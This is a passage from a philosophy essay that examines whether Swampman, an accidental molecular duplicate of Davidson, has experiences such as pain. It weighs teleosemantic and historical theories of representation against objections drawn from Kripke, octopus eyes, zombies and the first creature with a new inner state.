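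The reply answers Schulte's objection as he put it, because a relation to the past can explain a pattern that nothing inside each member explains. But it is doubtful that explaining why a cluster of features is common also explains what makes something a member. Most lenses are clear, smooth and evenly curved, and these features go together because people grind lenses to focus light. A bead of natural glass that happened to have all three would focus light too. Most people would say it was a lens that nobody had made, though one could insist that it only works like a lens.

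Papineau says the historical part of his theory is perhaps "peripheral" to understanding representation, and he is happy for others to analyse representation using functions that have no historical basis. He holds only that history explains why representation is a single natural kind.

### Two laboratories

Richmond accepts Millikan's reply to the usual Swampman objection. We can't learn what representation is by examining Swampman unless we already know that he represents, and nobody has shown that he does. But Richmond thinks we can still use Swampman to show how scientific explanations work, even if he isn't an example of anything scientists study.

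Richmond models the argument on the case of a student who thinks that quantum mechanics requires conscious observers because physicists talk about observation. Her teacher asks her to imagine a universe without consciousness in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and runs a standard experiment. The usual explanations and predictions would be as good there as here, so they don't depend on consciousness. It doesn't matter that no such universe exists. Scientists reason in a similar way when they show a toad a piece of cardboard and it hunts the cardboard as if it were a worm. They conclude that the features the cardboard lacks aren't needed to set off the hunting, and the fact that the cardboard isn't a worm doesn't undermine that conclusion.

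Richmond then imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another. Neither team knows which man it has. Both run memory tests, scan the brain and build models that describe it as representing things. Richmond finds no way in which the team with Swampman would do worse at explaining how its man remembers, recognises objects or finds his way around, so the explanations can't depend on a history of selection. If a scientific kind is whatever it has to be to do its explanatory job, as teleosemanticists themselves maintain, we shouldn't define representation by selection either.

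A known weakness of the method is that another part of an animal's brain may take over from a damaged one. The animal's success then doesn't show that the damaged part normally does nothing. Richmond sees nothing that could take over for Swampman's missing history, especially as the two teams don't know which subject they have. Some teleosemanticists would say that Swampman starts to acquire a history of selection as soon as he learns anything, so Richmond suggests bringing him to the laboratory before he does.

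The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that we need history to explain what a particular brain is doing. It is weaker evidence against Papineau, who uses history to explain why frogs, monkeys and people have similar systems at all. Studying one man can't answer that question. Richmond denies that cognitive science mainly generalises across species, and he is surely right that much of it doesn't. But if laboratory work uses one notion of representation and comparative biology uses another, Swampman represents in the first sense but not the second, and the dispute about him starts to look verbal, like the one about the squirrel.

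Richmond limits his conclusion to representation in cognitive science. But suppose the two men went to a pain clinic. The staff could explain both men's reflexes, brain activity and responses to painkillers equally well, so if pain is whatever it must be to support such explanations, it doesn't depend on selection. A follower of Dretske can reply that the staff have explained only what pain and its analogue have in common. The thought experiment can't refute him, but it leaves his view without support from the science of pain.

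### The octopus's eye

The parity argument began with the claim that an organ is an eye only if it has the right selected function. In *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, Paul Griffiths argues against the general view behind this claim, that biologists define the parts of animals by what selection favoured them for. Griffiths holds that anatomists mostly sort parts by homology. Organs in different species are homologous if they are versions of the same organ, which usually means that they descend from a single organ in a common ancestor. A sparrow's wing, a lizard's front leg and a front fin in certain fish are all homologous. The incus, a small bone in our middle ear, is homologous to a bone that supports the jaw in other vertebrates, so the two count as the same bone even though their functions differ.

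Karen Neander had used cases of malfunction to argue for selected functions, since a heart that can't pump is still a heart. Griffiths answers that homology explains these cases just as well, because a diseased heart descends from the same ancestral organ as a healthy one. Some biologists also call parts homologous when the same process of development produces them, so shared ancestors aren't always needed. Griffiths gives the example of his own damaged third lumbar vertebra, which is still a vertebra because it comes from the same repeated pattern of growth as the others in his spine.

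He also argues that classification by selected function depends on classification by homology. An organ has a selected function only if it belongs to a line of organs that selection favoured for some effect. Organs don't reproduce themselves, so they form a line only because an organ in a parent corresponds to one in its offspring, and that correspondence is homology. We therefore can't say what selection favoured an organ for without first identifying which earlier organs it corresponds to. Homology doesn't depend on function in the same way, since harmful mutations in two species can be homologous without having a selected function.

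If this is right, Swampman's organs have no selected function because they don't correspond to organs in any ancestor. They aren't developmentally homologous to ours either, because he hasn't developed from anything when he first appears. A biologist would have good reason to deny that he has vertebrate eyes.

But "eye" covers more than vertebrate eyes. Octopuses have camera eyes, as we do, and Griffiths cites the camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, as structures that are alike without being homologous. Vertebrates and insects do build their very different eyes with some of the same genetic mechanisms, which may go back to a light-sensitive layer that existed before either kind of eye, but they didn't inherit the eyes themselves from a common ancestor. If an octopus has eyes, descent from a common ancestral eye can't be what makes something an eye.

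An octopus's eye may count as an eye because it was selected for seeing, as ours was in a separate lineage. Griffiths treats "wing" like this, since birds and bats evolved their wings independently and selection for flight largely explains both. On this account, Swampman has no eyes. But an organ could also count as an eye because of what it does now or how it is built, and then he would have them. The octopus fits either account. In favour of selection, Papineau could say that it explains why lenses and light-sensitive layers keep turning up together. He admits, though, that the members of a functional kind have only a few things in common. Our eyes have a blind spot where the nerve fibres leave the retina, and an octopus's eyes do not, because its fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells. Dissecting one kind of eye therefore tells you less about the other than dissecting one frog tells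 you about another frog. This makes "eye" a looser kind than the parity argument needs. If we can apply the word to an octopus's organs, it is hard to see what we would get wrong by applying it to Swampman's.

"Human" is a much better example of a kind defined by history. In *Scientific Realism with Historical Essences*, Godman says that an essence should settle which things belong to a kind and explain why they are alike. Common ancestry does both for species. When biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, they also stopped expecting fish to be like whales. Godman adds in a note that we are not entitled to assume that what holds for tigers will hold for "swamp tigers", which, like the swampcow, have the wrong ancestry to belong to the species. This applies to an animal that we merely find similar to a tiger. If we knew that it was an exact duplicate, we would have good reason to expect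 it to be as dangerous as a tiger.

Pain can't be much like a species. An octopus could never be human, however much it came to resemble us, because it has the wrong ancestors. If pain were a historical kind in this sense, and pain evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, then whatever an octopus feels when it is injured wouldn't be pain. Few people would accept that argument, even if they doubted for other reasons that octopuses feel anything. Anyone who wants experiences to depend on history and still to occur in separate lineages has to model them on eyes, which evolved more than once, though this comparison is less secure than the one with being human.

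### Where experiences belong

We therefore need a reason other than the Swampman case to think that selection makes a state an experience. The obvious one is that felt character is a kind of representational content, and that such content depends on selection. But the first claim is disputed, and Papineau and Richmond disagree about the second. Together, the two claims are also the original argument that Swampman has no experiences, so they can't independently support a reply meant to make that conclusion easier to accept.

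Millikan's argument for history starts from what thoughts are about, rather than from kinds. She asks what makes a thought of Swampman's about Davidson's wife. It can't be only the occasions when he meets her, since he might mistake her sister for her in the garden and never find out. If it is his tendency to recognise her in various possible circumstances, we need to know which circumstances count, because he wouldn't recognise her in a clever disguise and would be fooled by a lookalike living in Australia. Millikan sees no principled way to choose without appealing to the past. This is a serious argument about thoughts of particular people and things, but it doesn't carry over to headaches. A headache needn't be about a particular person or thing, and it hurts whether or not anything determines what it is about.

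One could also apply Papineau's test directly to pain by asking what explains the features that go with it. Many kinds of injured animal guard the wound, stop feeding and learn to avoid the place where they were hurt. If these habits evolved separately in different lineages, similar selection would explain why they occur together. But this would show only that the pattern of behaviour is a functional kind. To include the feeling in the cluster, we would have to know that it accompanies the behaviour in animals unlike us, and we are directly acquainted with the feeling only in our own case. The feeling and the behaviour do go together in humans, but common ancestry or similar brains could explain that.

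The case for classing pain with water is more straightforward. An anaesthetic takes away pain by changing the present state of the nervous system, without changing the past. This doesn't prove that the past is irrelevant, because a match can destroy a banknote even though whether the note is genuine depends on who printed it. But people made the worth of banknotes depend on their origin to stop forgery, and it is hard to think of a comparable reason in the case of pain.

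If pain is defined by its make-up, as water is, then Swampman has it, because he has the same make-up as Davidson. Saul Kripke argued that pain differs from water in one important respect, since whatever feels like pain is pain, but this doesn't support the view that Swampman feels nothing. Tying pain to one particular make-up would also make it hard to explain how octopuses, whose brains are very unlike ours, could feel pain. We could instead say that any state with the right causal role is a pain. Swampman has a state with that role too, and this claim is part of the analogue reply itself.

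## The objection that experiences, unlike eyes, are felt

When Swampman holds his burnt hand under the tap, he is, according to the analogue reply, in a state that functions like pain but is not an experience. If there is something it is like for him to be in that state, it is an experience by definition, and the reply is wrong to deny him experiences. If there isn't, he feels nothing, and people who asked what he lacks were asking about feeling, since they already knew he would run the tap.

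This dilemma doesn't depend on the definition of "experience", which only determines what we call the state. We can avoid the word by asking whether Swampman's hand hurts. If a defender answers that it doesn't, he can't then offer the analogue as a substitute for the hurting, because he has just denied that there is any hurting.

Eyes raise no such dilemma. An organ that lets in light, focuses it and turns it into nerve signals does everything we want from an eye. If a surgeon grafted one of Swampman's corneas onto a woman who had lost her own, she would see through it, and nobody would ask whether the cornea itself felt anything.

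Eyes also help to give their owners visual experiences, and if we count that as part of their work, then on Dretske's theory Swampman's organs don't do all of it. The fault doesn't seem to be in the organs, since one of them works perfectly well in the woman with the graft. Still, the comparison with eyes looks harmless only because we leave giving us visual experiences out of what eyes are for.

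### Why pain is not like water

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan and Neander hold that a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible, like water that isn't H2O. A defence of this kind should explain what people are really imagining when they make the mistake. In the water case, they are imagining a different liquid, such as XYZ. Similarly, someone who thinks she is imagining a thinking Swampman may be imagining a creature who talks sensibly and finds his way home, and wrongly describing what he does as thinking.

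Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, gives a reason to doubt that this could work for pain. He was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that pain is a certain physical state, such as the stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Identity theorists often compared this claim to the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke points out that we pick out heat by the sensation it gives us, but that heat only happens to cause this sensation. Other creatures might get the same sensation from something else, and a fire would still be hot if nobody were there to feel it.

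We pick out pain, like heat, by how it feels, but pain can't exist without that feeling. If everything seems to someone exactly as it would if she were in pain, then she is in pain. Kripke illustrates the difference by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, though he has to do something more to make creatures feel it as heat. Once he has created a pain, he doesn't have to do anything more to make it hurt.

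A defender of the analogue reply who uses the comparison with water needs something that stands to pain as XYZ stands to water. It would have to seem just like pain to the person who had it and yet not be pain. If Kripke is right, no such thing is possible, so if you imagine Swampman's burn from the inside, with the throbbing, you have imagined a pain and not something that only resembles one. You might still be wrong to imagine that Swampman could have it.

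Thoughts are different because there is more to a thought than how it seems to the thinker. Two people could have the same sentence run through their heads while thinking about different liquids. The defence might therefore work for Swampman's beliefs but fail for his burn.

Kripke's point implies that if Swampman's state feels to him like pain, then it is pain. This doesn't prove that Swampman feels anything, and Dretske can accept it because he thinks the state doesn't feel like anything. But it does rule out the intermediate position that Swampman has a state that seems to him to hurt but doesn't.

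The same lecture contains a second argument that comes closer to refuting the historical view. Many identity theorists said that a brain state is a pain because of its causal role, which it might not have had. The same state could then have existed without being a pain, just as Benjamin Franklin could have existed without inventing bifocals. Kripke calls this idea "self-evidently absurd", because it implies that the very pain you have now could have existed without being a sensation.

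Dretske's view looks open to the same charge. Davidson's brain state could have come about by accident, as Swampman's did. If Davidson's pain is that brain state, his pain could have existed without hurting.

A defender could answer the objection by treating pain like sunburn and denying that the pain is the brain state. They could then say that an accident might have produced the brain state but couldn't have produced the pain. This is consistent, but it gives up the simple idea that a pain is something going on in the brain.

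### An internalism already abandoned

Dretske and Tye, the two main strong representationalists, both take the objection seriously. Pautz reports in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism* that Dretske concedes it seems "obvious" that inner duplicates must feel alike, and that Tye calls it "deeply counterintuitive" to deny this. Pautz also reports that Tye earlier allowed that Swampman has experiences, but by 2012 had moved to a historical theory like Dretske's.

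Dretske replies that the intuition that duplicates must feel alike reflects a view of the mind that philosophers have already given up in the case of thought. Putnam had argued that a person on Earth and her twin on a planet with XYZ mean different things by "water", even if nothing inside them differs in any relevant way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts that Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point from the meanings of words to thoughts. If we were wrong to suppose that twins must think alike, perhaps we are also wrong to suppose that they must feel alike. Dretske adds that we might also have at first mistaken accidental copies of hearts and petrol gauges for real ones.

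The first of two replies to this objection comes from Putnam's own example. The twins' thoughts differ because different things would make them true. When the woman on Earth thinks that there is water in her glass, she is right only if it contains H2O, and her twin is right only if hers contains XYZ. The two drinks can still taste the same, and the example is striking partly because they do. So philosophers gave up internalism about thought for a reason that doesn't apply to a headache.

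Pautz suggests a reply on behalf of Dretske's opponents. Our first intuition about petrol gauges disappears once we briefly reflect on what a gauge is for, but our intuition about headaches remains after reflection. The mistake about gauges therefore gives us little reason to distrust the intuition about headaches.

Dretske also argues more directly that the best physicalist theories of experience conflict with the intuition that inner duplicates feel alike, so we should reject the intuition. Pautz shares the intuition, but he develops this argument further than most critics do. Suppose a tomato looks round to you. Your experience then matches the world only if there is something round in front of you, and this is true even if you are hallucinating. Imagine a brain exactly like yours that forms by accident in a vat and stays there all its life. If it has the same experience, it is related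 to roundness in the same way. But it has never encountered anything round and has no hands to reach for it, so it is hard to say what physical relation connects it with roundness rather than with some other shape. Pautz concludes that anyone who grants it the experience must treat the relation as basic and unexplained.

This is a serious problem, but it has little bearing on Swampman. Unlike the brain in the vat, he has working eyes and hands that respond differently to round and square things. A theory based on those responses could explain why a pan looks round to him without mentioning his past. The argument therefore favours theories that appeal to things outside the head, and theories that appeal to the past are only one kind. Pautz himself thinks thought experiments can't settle whether inner duplicates feel alike, and that any case for saying they do has to be empirical.

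Dretske's reply is attractive partly because of his view of what a felt quality is. He imagines a parasite that attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is at about 18°C. Dretske says the host feels 18°C to the parasite. That temperature is a property of the host, so, he argues, anyone who knows what it is knows the quality of the parasite's experience. McIntyre objects that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, although it has only one temperature. Dretske could say that the hands register different things, such as heat leaving one hand and entering the other. It is harder to answer McIntyre's other objection, that most of us know perfectly well how lukewarm water feels but have only a vague idea of what temperature is.

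Suppose Dretske is right anyway, and felt qualities are on the surfaces of things. Swampman is standing barefoot on kitchen tiles that are at 18°C. The tiles have that property whoever stands on them. The dilemma is about whether Swampman is aware of it, and moving the qualities out of the head doesn't help to answer that question.

### An analogue of feeling

A defender might apply the analogue reply again and suggest that "something it is like" also names a historical kind. On this view, Davidson's state has the property that the phrase names, while Swampman's has only a counterpart of it, which does for him whatever feeling does for Davidson. The dilemma would then have overlooked the possibility that Swampman's state is neither felt nor blank.

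We can ask of the counterpart, as we did of the state, whether there is anything it is like for Swampman to have it. If he feels his hand throb, he is in pain, because, as Kripke argued, whatever feels like pain is pain. If he doesn't, the counterpart occurs without his feeling anything, which was the second half of the dilemma. A counterpart of the counterpart would raise the same question. I suspect the suggestion is tempting only because it is so easy to imagine the counterpart as a feeling with another name.

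The comparison with sunburn is the best case for the suggestion. Denying that a burn from a lamp is sunburn is pedantic but harmless, because the lamp burn hurts just as much. Perhaps denying that Swampman has feelings is equally pedantic. But if the states he shares with Davidson can also hurt, then he has experiences in the ordinary sense, and the defender has accepted the first half of the dilemma while refusing to use the word "experience". A strong representationalist can't take even this position, because on her theory a state without content has no felt character.

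In one version, which would be a real third option, it might be neither true nor false that there is something it is like to be Swampman. In every case we have come across, feelings have gone with both a certain kind of brain and a certain kind of past, so our use of the word "feeling" may never have settled which of the two matters. Ordinary usage likewise doesn't settle whether two of Millikan's four conditions are enough for a thought. Many people will find this option hard to make sense of, since it is difficult to imagine a hand that neither hurts nor doesn't. It also wouldn't save the analogue reply, according to which Swampman definitely has no experiences.

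### How we think about pain

Some physicalists think our intuitions about experience come from the peculiar way we think about it. They say we have phenomenal concepts, which we normally acquire by having an experience and use by having it again or imagining it. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen anything red. When she sees a red rose, she learns what it is like to see red. According to Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Mary has acquired a new concept of an experience she could already think about in physical terms, and has not discovered a non-physical fact.

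Papineau uses this to explain why it seems wrong to say that pain is the activity of certain neurons. When you think about pain with a phenomenal concept, you call up a faint version of the pain, but you don't when you think about neurons, so it is easy to conclude that the description in terms of neurons leaves the pain out. This inference is a fallacy because hardly any concepts contain what they refer to; thinking about measles, for example, doesn't involve having it.

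This gives Papineau an answer to Kripke, who had challenged identity theorists to explain why it seems that pain and the brain state could have occurred without each other. Papineau replies that it seems this way simply because they seem to be two things. The claim that pain is neural activity seems false to us, just as "Cicero is Tully" seems false to someone who believes they were two different Romans. He accepts that "pain", unlike "water", couldn't have turned out to refer to something else. But he thinks that someone can feel pain, and think about it by means of the feeling, without knowing what it is made of.

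If introspection doesn't reveal the nature of pain, a defender of the historical view can say that part of its nature might be a history of selection, which you couldn't discover by having a headache. Whatever feels like pain would still be pain, but nothing could feel like pain without the right history. The defender can also say that the historical view seems to leave out the fact that pain hurts for the same reason that every physical theory does.

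The fallacy that Papineau describes is a fair answer to one complaint, but it is just as good an answer for someone who thinks that pain is whatever the neurons are doing now, so it doesn't support a historical account in particular. It also doesn't explain why Swampman bothers people. The fallacy makes it easy to imagine a brain like ours without any pain, so if it were the only thing at work, a painless Swampman would seem quite natural. People are bothered because they think a brain exactly like Davidson's ought to have the same pain.

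The defender could say instead that when we picture Swampman's burnt hand, we imagine a pain and then attribute it to him, as children do with dolls. We may well do this, but we do the same when we picture Davidson's burnt hand, and nobody thinks we are wrong to attribute pain to Davidson.

### Saying "I am in pain"

Swampman pulls his hand away from the pan and says, "I am in pain." If none of his states has any content, he hasn't asserted anything, so what he said isn't false. He also isn't lying or mistaken, because he has no beliefs.

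Davidson believed that a newly formed creature could come to think, given time, and Dretske believed that experiences depend on evolution. Someone who accepted both claims would have to accept the stranger conclusion that in ten years Swampman might speak English and still never have had a pain. "I am in pain" could then be sincere and false every time he said it. Or it could be true, if by then his word "pain" referred to the state that regularly makes him say it, as "water" refers to XYZ on the other planet. Which is right presumably depends on whether he means to use the word as other people do.

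The view that Swampman has feelings but no thoughts faces the reverse difficulty. Papineau holds that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences because their job in our thinking is to gather information about those experiences, and that how they feel is incidental to this. If having such a job depends on the past, a newly formed Swampman could be in agony but unable to think that he was.

Suppose you wonder whether you were formed by lightning a minute ago. You seem to remember breakfast, but so would a duplicate. Dretske, in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, recalls that Bertrand Russell asked how we know the whole world wasn't created a few moments ago, complete with memory traces, fossils and history books. This is usually a doubt about the past, but if experiences depend on history, it is also a doubt about whether you are feeling anything now.

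The same theory seems to make some other things far too easy to know. If you can tell by introspection that you have a headache, and headaches require a history of selection, you could work out that natural selection took place without studying the natural world. Dretske discusses a puzzle of this form about peanuts. If nobody can think about peanuts without having interacted with them, or with whatever else the concept requires, it seems you could discover that there have been peanuts just by noticing what you were thinking about.

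Dretske's solution is that you learn by introspection what you think, but not that you think it. He compares this with a telephone call in which Clyde hears his friend Harold say that he is going on holiday. Clyde learns what Harold said by listening, but several practical jokers can imitate Harold perfectly, so he has to have the call traced to learn that the caller was Harold. Dretske thinks memory works similarly. He remembers that he had granola for breakfast, but memory isn't how he knows that there is a past. You can also read the temperature off a thermometer, but you can't tell by looking at it that it is a thermometer and not a badly designed wind gauge, because that depends on what somebody made it for.

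Dretske says he only set out to show that this account of introspection is intelligible, and for thoughts it is. It is less convincing for pain. On this account, a woman with a burnt hand would know by introspection only that if she is feeling anything, it is a burning pain, but she will think she also knows that she is feeling something. The telephone call is also an imperfect comparison, because someone did call Clyde and he was unsure only who it was, whereas on Dretske's view Swampman has no experience to identify.

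In a companion paper, *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske uses "zombie" to mean a human-like creature that isn't conscious of anything, so his Swampman is a zombie. He assumes you know you aren't one and asks how you know. It can't be because of anything you see, since the tree in front of you would be just the same if you weren't aware of it.

It seems obvious that pain is better evidence than trees that you aren't a zombie, since a zombie can't have pain. Dretske replies by inventing the word "crock" for a rock that you see. There are no crocks in a world where you aren't conscious, but looking for one won't show you that you are conscious, because crocks look exactly like rocks. He then supposes that something, which he calls protopain, remains of a pain when you take away your awareness of it. On his theory, this is the bodily injury or irritation that you become aware of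 when it hurts. A zombie could have plenty of protopain. Protopain has all the properties you are aware of when you feel pain, so you can't tell from those properties that you have pain and not just protopain.

One objection is that a pain is your awareness of an injury, not the injury itself, and that you are aware of this awareness too. Dretske doubts that you are. You find out that there is beer in the fridge by seeing the beer, he argues, but you don't find out that you are seeing beer by having an experience of your experience. Saying that you know by introspection only names a way of knowing that nobody has explained, and insisting that you know doesn't explain it either.

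The objector should reject Dretske's step of giving protopain all the properties you are aware of in feeling pain. If Kripke is right, you are aware above all of the hurting, and an injury that nobody feels doesn't hurt. Dretske's argument works only for someone who already accepts that the felt character belongs to what an experience represents, here the state of the hand. Ramm gives a different reply, arguing that awareness has its own felt character and that this could be how we know we aren't zombies. The historical view would then again face the problem that it lets us prove natural selection from an armchair.

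Several philosophers suggested a quicker answer to Dretske. If zombies have no beliefs, anyone who believes that she isn't a zombie must be right. Likewise, if newly formed creatures have no beliefs, anyone who believes that she wasn't formed by lightning a second ago must be right. Dretske wasn't satisfied, because a belief can be guaranteed to be true without being knowledge. Suppose people can't live without some chemical they have never heard of. Someone who guessed that there was such a chemical in her blood couldn't be wrong, since she would have to be alive to guess, but she wouldn't know it.

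You have good ordinary evidence that you weren't formed by lightning, since that is extremely unlikely and you probably have a birth certificate. But it is odd that such evidence should bear on whether your tooth aches. Dretske can say that it needn't, because he denies that we have to know everything that follows from what we know. You could then know what you are feeling without knowing that you have feelings at all. In a note to the paper on knowing what you think, Dretske accepts roughly this and says that he is sceptical about the claim that we have thoughts and experiences. The puzzle about trees and crocks arises even if pain depends only on the present state of the brain, so the historical view isn't responsible for all of this trouble. But it does add a specific and physically possible way of being wrong about your toothache, and most people don't think there is one.

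### Swampman and the zombie

Philosophers who argue against physicalism need a zombie that meets a stricter condition than Dretske's. Physicalism, or materialism, must hold, as Kripke puts it, that a physical description of the world is complete and that any mental facts follow from it by necessity. A body like ours without experiences would not be enough to refute this. There would have to be a possible world physically identical to ours, including its past, in which people's duplicates felt nothing.

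A painless Swampman does not threaten physicalism, because his world has a different physical past from Davidson's. Pautz credits theories like Dretske's with explaining why duplicates with the same past and surroundings must have the same experiences. So when Dretske and Lycan allow that there could be zombies, they can mean beings who match us only in their present bodies.

The historical view also offers an answer to part of Kripke's argument. Kripke thought that after God had made C-fibres and stimulated them, he would still have had to make creatures feel the stimulation as pain. An identity theorist has to deny this. A follower of Dretske can agree that God had more to do, but hold that the extra task was entirely physical, because it consisted in arranging a very long period of natural selection beforehand.

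But we can imagine that God arranged the natural selection as well, and it still seems possible that the resulting creatures would be zombies, who feel nothing. If it is puzzling that a brain state should hurt, it is no less puzzling that it should hurt because of what happened to earlier brains. To explain why such zombies aren't really possible, the historical theorist needs something like Papineau's account of phenomenal concepts, which any other physicalist could also use.

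The zombie is especially awkward for the analogue reply. Philosophers invented it as an example of a creature that does everything we do but has no feelings. It groans, holds its head and takes aspirin, so it also has functional analogues of experiences, and these have the proper ancestry. If such analogues made up for the missing experiences in Swampman, they would also make up for them in the zombie, and the zombie would no longer be a good example of a creature that lacks something we have.

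## What experiences cause if their analogues cause the same behaviour

Suppose Davidson and Swampman each burn a hand and hold it under the cold tap. On Dretske's view, only Davidson feels pain. Since the same nerves fired in both men and moved their arms in the same way, it is hard to find anything that Davidson's pain added. A defender of the analogue reply welcomes this, because it explains how Swampman can manage without pain. But the more of pain's effects the analogue can produce, the less is left for pain itself to cause, and most of us think we run the tap because the burn hurts.

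One could put the worry down to a far-fetched story about lightning. Peters argues that the same thing must have happened to real animals.

### The first creature with a feeling

At one time no animal represented anything, and later some did. Peters imagines a population of simple creatures just before the change. A random mutation gives one of them, whom he calls C1, a new inner state, R. R occurs when a certain thing, X, is nearby, and it makes her do something useful. If X is a snake, for instance, R makes her back away. She lives longer as a result and has many offspring, who inherit R and also back away from snakes.

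A teleosemanticist has to treat the mother and her offspring differently. C1 got R from a mutation, so there were no earlier instances of R for selection to have favoured. Her offspring have R because it helped to keep their mother alive. The argument then goes:

1. In C1, R has no history of selection, so it has no content.
2. In her offspring, R has such a history, though a short one, so it has content.
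3. R makes C1 and her offspring behave in the same way when X is near.
4. If experiences are a kind of content, the first creature whose state met all the other conditions for being an experience was in C1's position. She felt nothing, while her offspring, who behaved just as she did, felt something.
5. So being an experience makes no difference to what a state does.

One generation may be too short for selection to have any effect, but the argument doesn't depend on the number. If selection takes ten generations, the eleventh will feel something the first ten didn't. Some people may object that traits evolve gradually, so no creature suddenly acquires a new kind of state. Peters answers that he needs only a tiny difference between the last state without content and the first state with it.

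Swampman is an imaginary exact duplicate, whereas C1 existed, had ancestors (although they lacked R) and wasn't an exact copy of her offspring. Peters thinks the physical differences between C1 and her offspring don't matter, because R leads to the same behaviour in all of them. He adds that anyone worried about the differences can compare a single animal before and after learning has given one of its states a history. This is less convincing, since learning normally changes the brain. Still, the physical differences between C1 and her offspring don't much help a teleosemanticist, who holds that the offspring's states have content because of their history, not because of some small difference in their nerves.

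Papineau granted that actual Swampmen would threaten teleosemantics unless they were as rare as heavy water. Strong representationalists could similarly say that finding a Swampman would refute them, but that nobody has found one. Peters replies that this defence doesn't work against C1, because she was a real animal, whichever animal she was. There were also others like her, because every type of mental representation must have had a first owner.

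Papineau could reply that first owners are still extremely rare compared with all the animals that came after them. That reply is reasonable if the question is only how to classify something, since the way chemists classify heavy water doesn't change the water. But a strong representationalist who sets C1 aside must conclude that an animal felt nothing when it flinched and fled, and making a theory tidier is a poor reason to believe that.

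*Functions and mental representation* (Sebastián, 2016) describes how a laboratory might produce such a creature. A random number generator produces a string of 0s and 1s. A computer reads the string in pairs, and each of the four possible pairs stands for one of the four bases of DNA. A machine builds the DNA, and a technician puts it into a cell that can grow into a whole organism. Almost no string would produce anything that could live, but one might happen to produce a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman.

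Randoman wouldn't be a duplicate of any particular person, but he would owe his genes to chance, as Swampman owes his whole body to it. On theories that require natural selection for content, at least some of his states would therefore lack the content that ours have. A clone grown from a map of Davidson's DNA would be different, because copying would pass on Davidson's history. The cell that Randoman grows from is a product of evolution, but Sebastián replies that selection didn't favour such cells for indicating anything. He compares a machine that copies the horse in Picasso's *Guernica* by following a list of the painting's brushstrokes with a machine that hasn't copied the horse, because it follows a random list that happens to produce the same picture.

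Randoman is no more actual than Swampman until someone grows him, so he can't refute a theory that is only about the actual world. But he makes it harder to claim that the case is too bizarre to judge, because he would break no law of nature, and he would grow up, learn to talk and go to school. His improbability doesn't matter much. As Sebastián points out, we don't think differently about the mind of a possible girl whose parents would meet only if one of them won the lottery ten years in a row.

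### What the hurting did

Peters thinks step 5 must be false. Conscious pain plainly makes us take our hands off hot plates, and if consciousness had never affected what animals did, it is unclear why it would have evolved. However, a spinal reflex starts to pull the hand away before we feel anything. Better examples are turning on a tap to cool the burn and reaching for oven gloves the next day, because spinal reflexes don't produce those actions.

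Consciousness may affect a creature's behaviour even if another creature behaves the same way without it. Similarly, if one colleague takes the bus to work and another cycles, both may arrive at nine, but the bus still carried its passenger. Peters's case is stronger than this because R moves C1's legs and her offspring's legs in the same way when they back away from snakes, as if both colleagues had taken the bus.

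A better reply is that sunburn makes skin peel, even though an identical burn from a lamp would make it peel too. Dretske can likewise say that pain makes Davidson run the tap, because the state that makes him do it is a pain. But its being a pain makes no difference to what he does. Dretske once described this problem for beliefs and desires, in a passage quoted in Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997). When a brick breaks a window, it is irrelevant that the brick was made in Hoboken, and the worry is that being a belief is just as irrelevant to what a belief makes us do.

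Hoboken's irrelevance isn't a problem, because nobody thought the town had anything to do with the window. But when Davidson says that he ran the tap because his hand hurt, he means that the hurting had something to do with it. Some defenders of the historical view can't use the reply in any case, because they answered Kripke by denying that the pain is the brain state, and so can't say that the pain causes whatever the brain state causes.

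The puzzle about evolution is older than C1. Peters reports that Graham Macdonald raised it in 1989 about the first mutants to have something like beliefs. If their states represented nothing, representation can't have helped them survive, and selection must have favoured the states for some other reason. Selection only explains why the states spread and adds nothing to them, so it is hard to see how representation arose at all.

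A teleosemanticist can fairly reply that for R to represent snakes is just for selection to have favoured it because it registered snakes and made its owners back away. On her theory, selection doesn't add content to R in addition to giving it this history. A state can acquire a history without changing internally, as a house can become the oldest in the street when someone knocks down an older one.

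This answer is less satisfying when the subject is feeling. According to Skokowski, Dretske holds that natural selection produced conscious experience but didn't select for consciousness itself. It selected for states that indicate things, and those states became experiences as a result. Dretske therefore seems to accept what Peters rejects. If Dretske is right, animals have survived because their states registered injuries, and never because the injuries hurt.

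Peters notes that his argument works against any historical account of function, and a defender of the comparison with organs might welcome that. The first heart pumped blood before it had the function of pumping blood, and later hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, not by having a function. Nobody finds this disturbing. If being an experience is like having a function, perhaps we shouldn't expect it to do anything either. But then a state would count as pain because of what its predecessors did, and its being pain would have no effects. This would make it easier to defend the view that Swampman loses nothing by lacking pain, but only because pain would be of no use to Davidson either.

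### When a duplicate would start to feel

If a state's history decides whether it is an experience, a duplicate's states should at some point have enough history to be experiences. For Dretske, Swampman's states never reach that point in his own lifetime, because the functions behind experience are inherited, not learned. Skokowski illustrates this with a child who sees a tree for the first time. She has the same visual experience as an adult standing in the same place, but does not yet believe that it is a tree.

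Even if Swampman's states have no content, his descendants' states might. Lalor argues that the first swampmen would have survived to have children only because their states matched their surroundings, so that match would help explain why the second generation existed. Lalor considers the objection that a whole race of swampmen could go on for ever without content, because evolution normally gives functions to traits one at a time, whereas swampmen would arrive with all their traits in place. Lalor replies that this would be an unusual but genuine case of natural selection.

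Suppose lightning also produces a woman in the same swamp, and she and Swampman have a daughter. Years later, the daughter and her father both pick up the same hot pan. Dretske's theory and Lalor's account of the second generation together imply that she is in pain and he isn't. A neurologist could find no difference between them that would explain this. Both would shout, and both would quieten after taking aspirin. The case would be less clear if the mother were an ordinary woman, because the girl would inherit half her genes from someone with the right ancestors.

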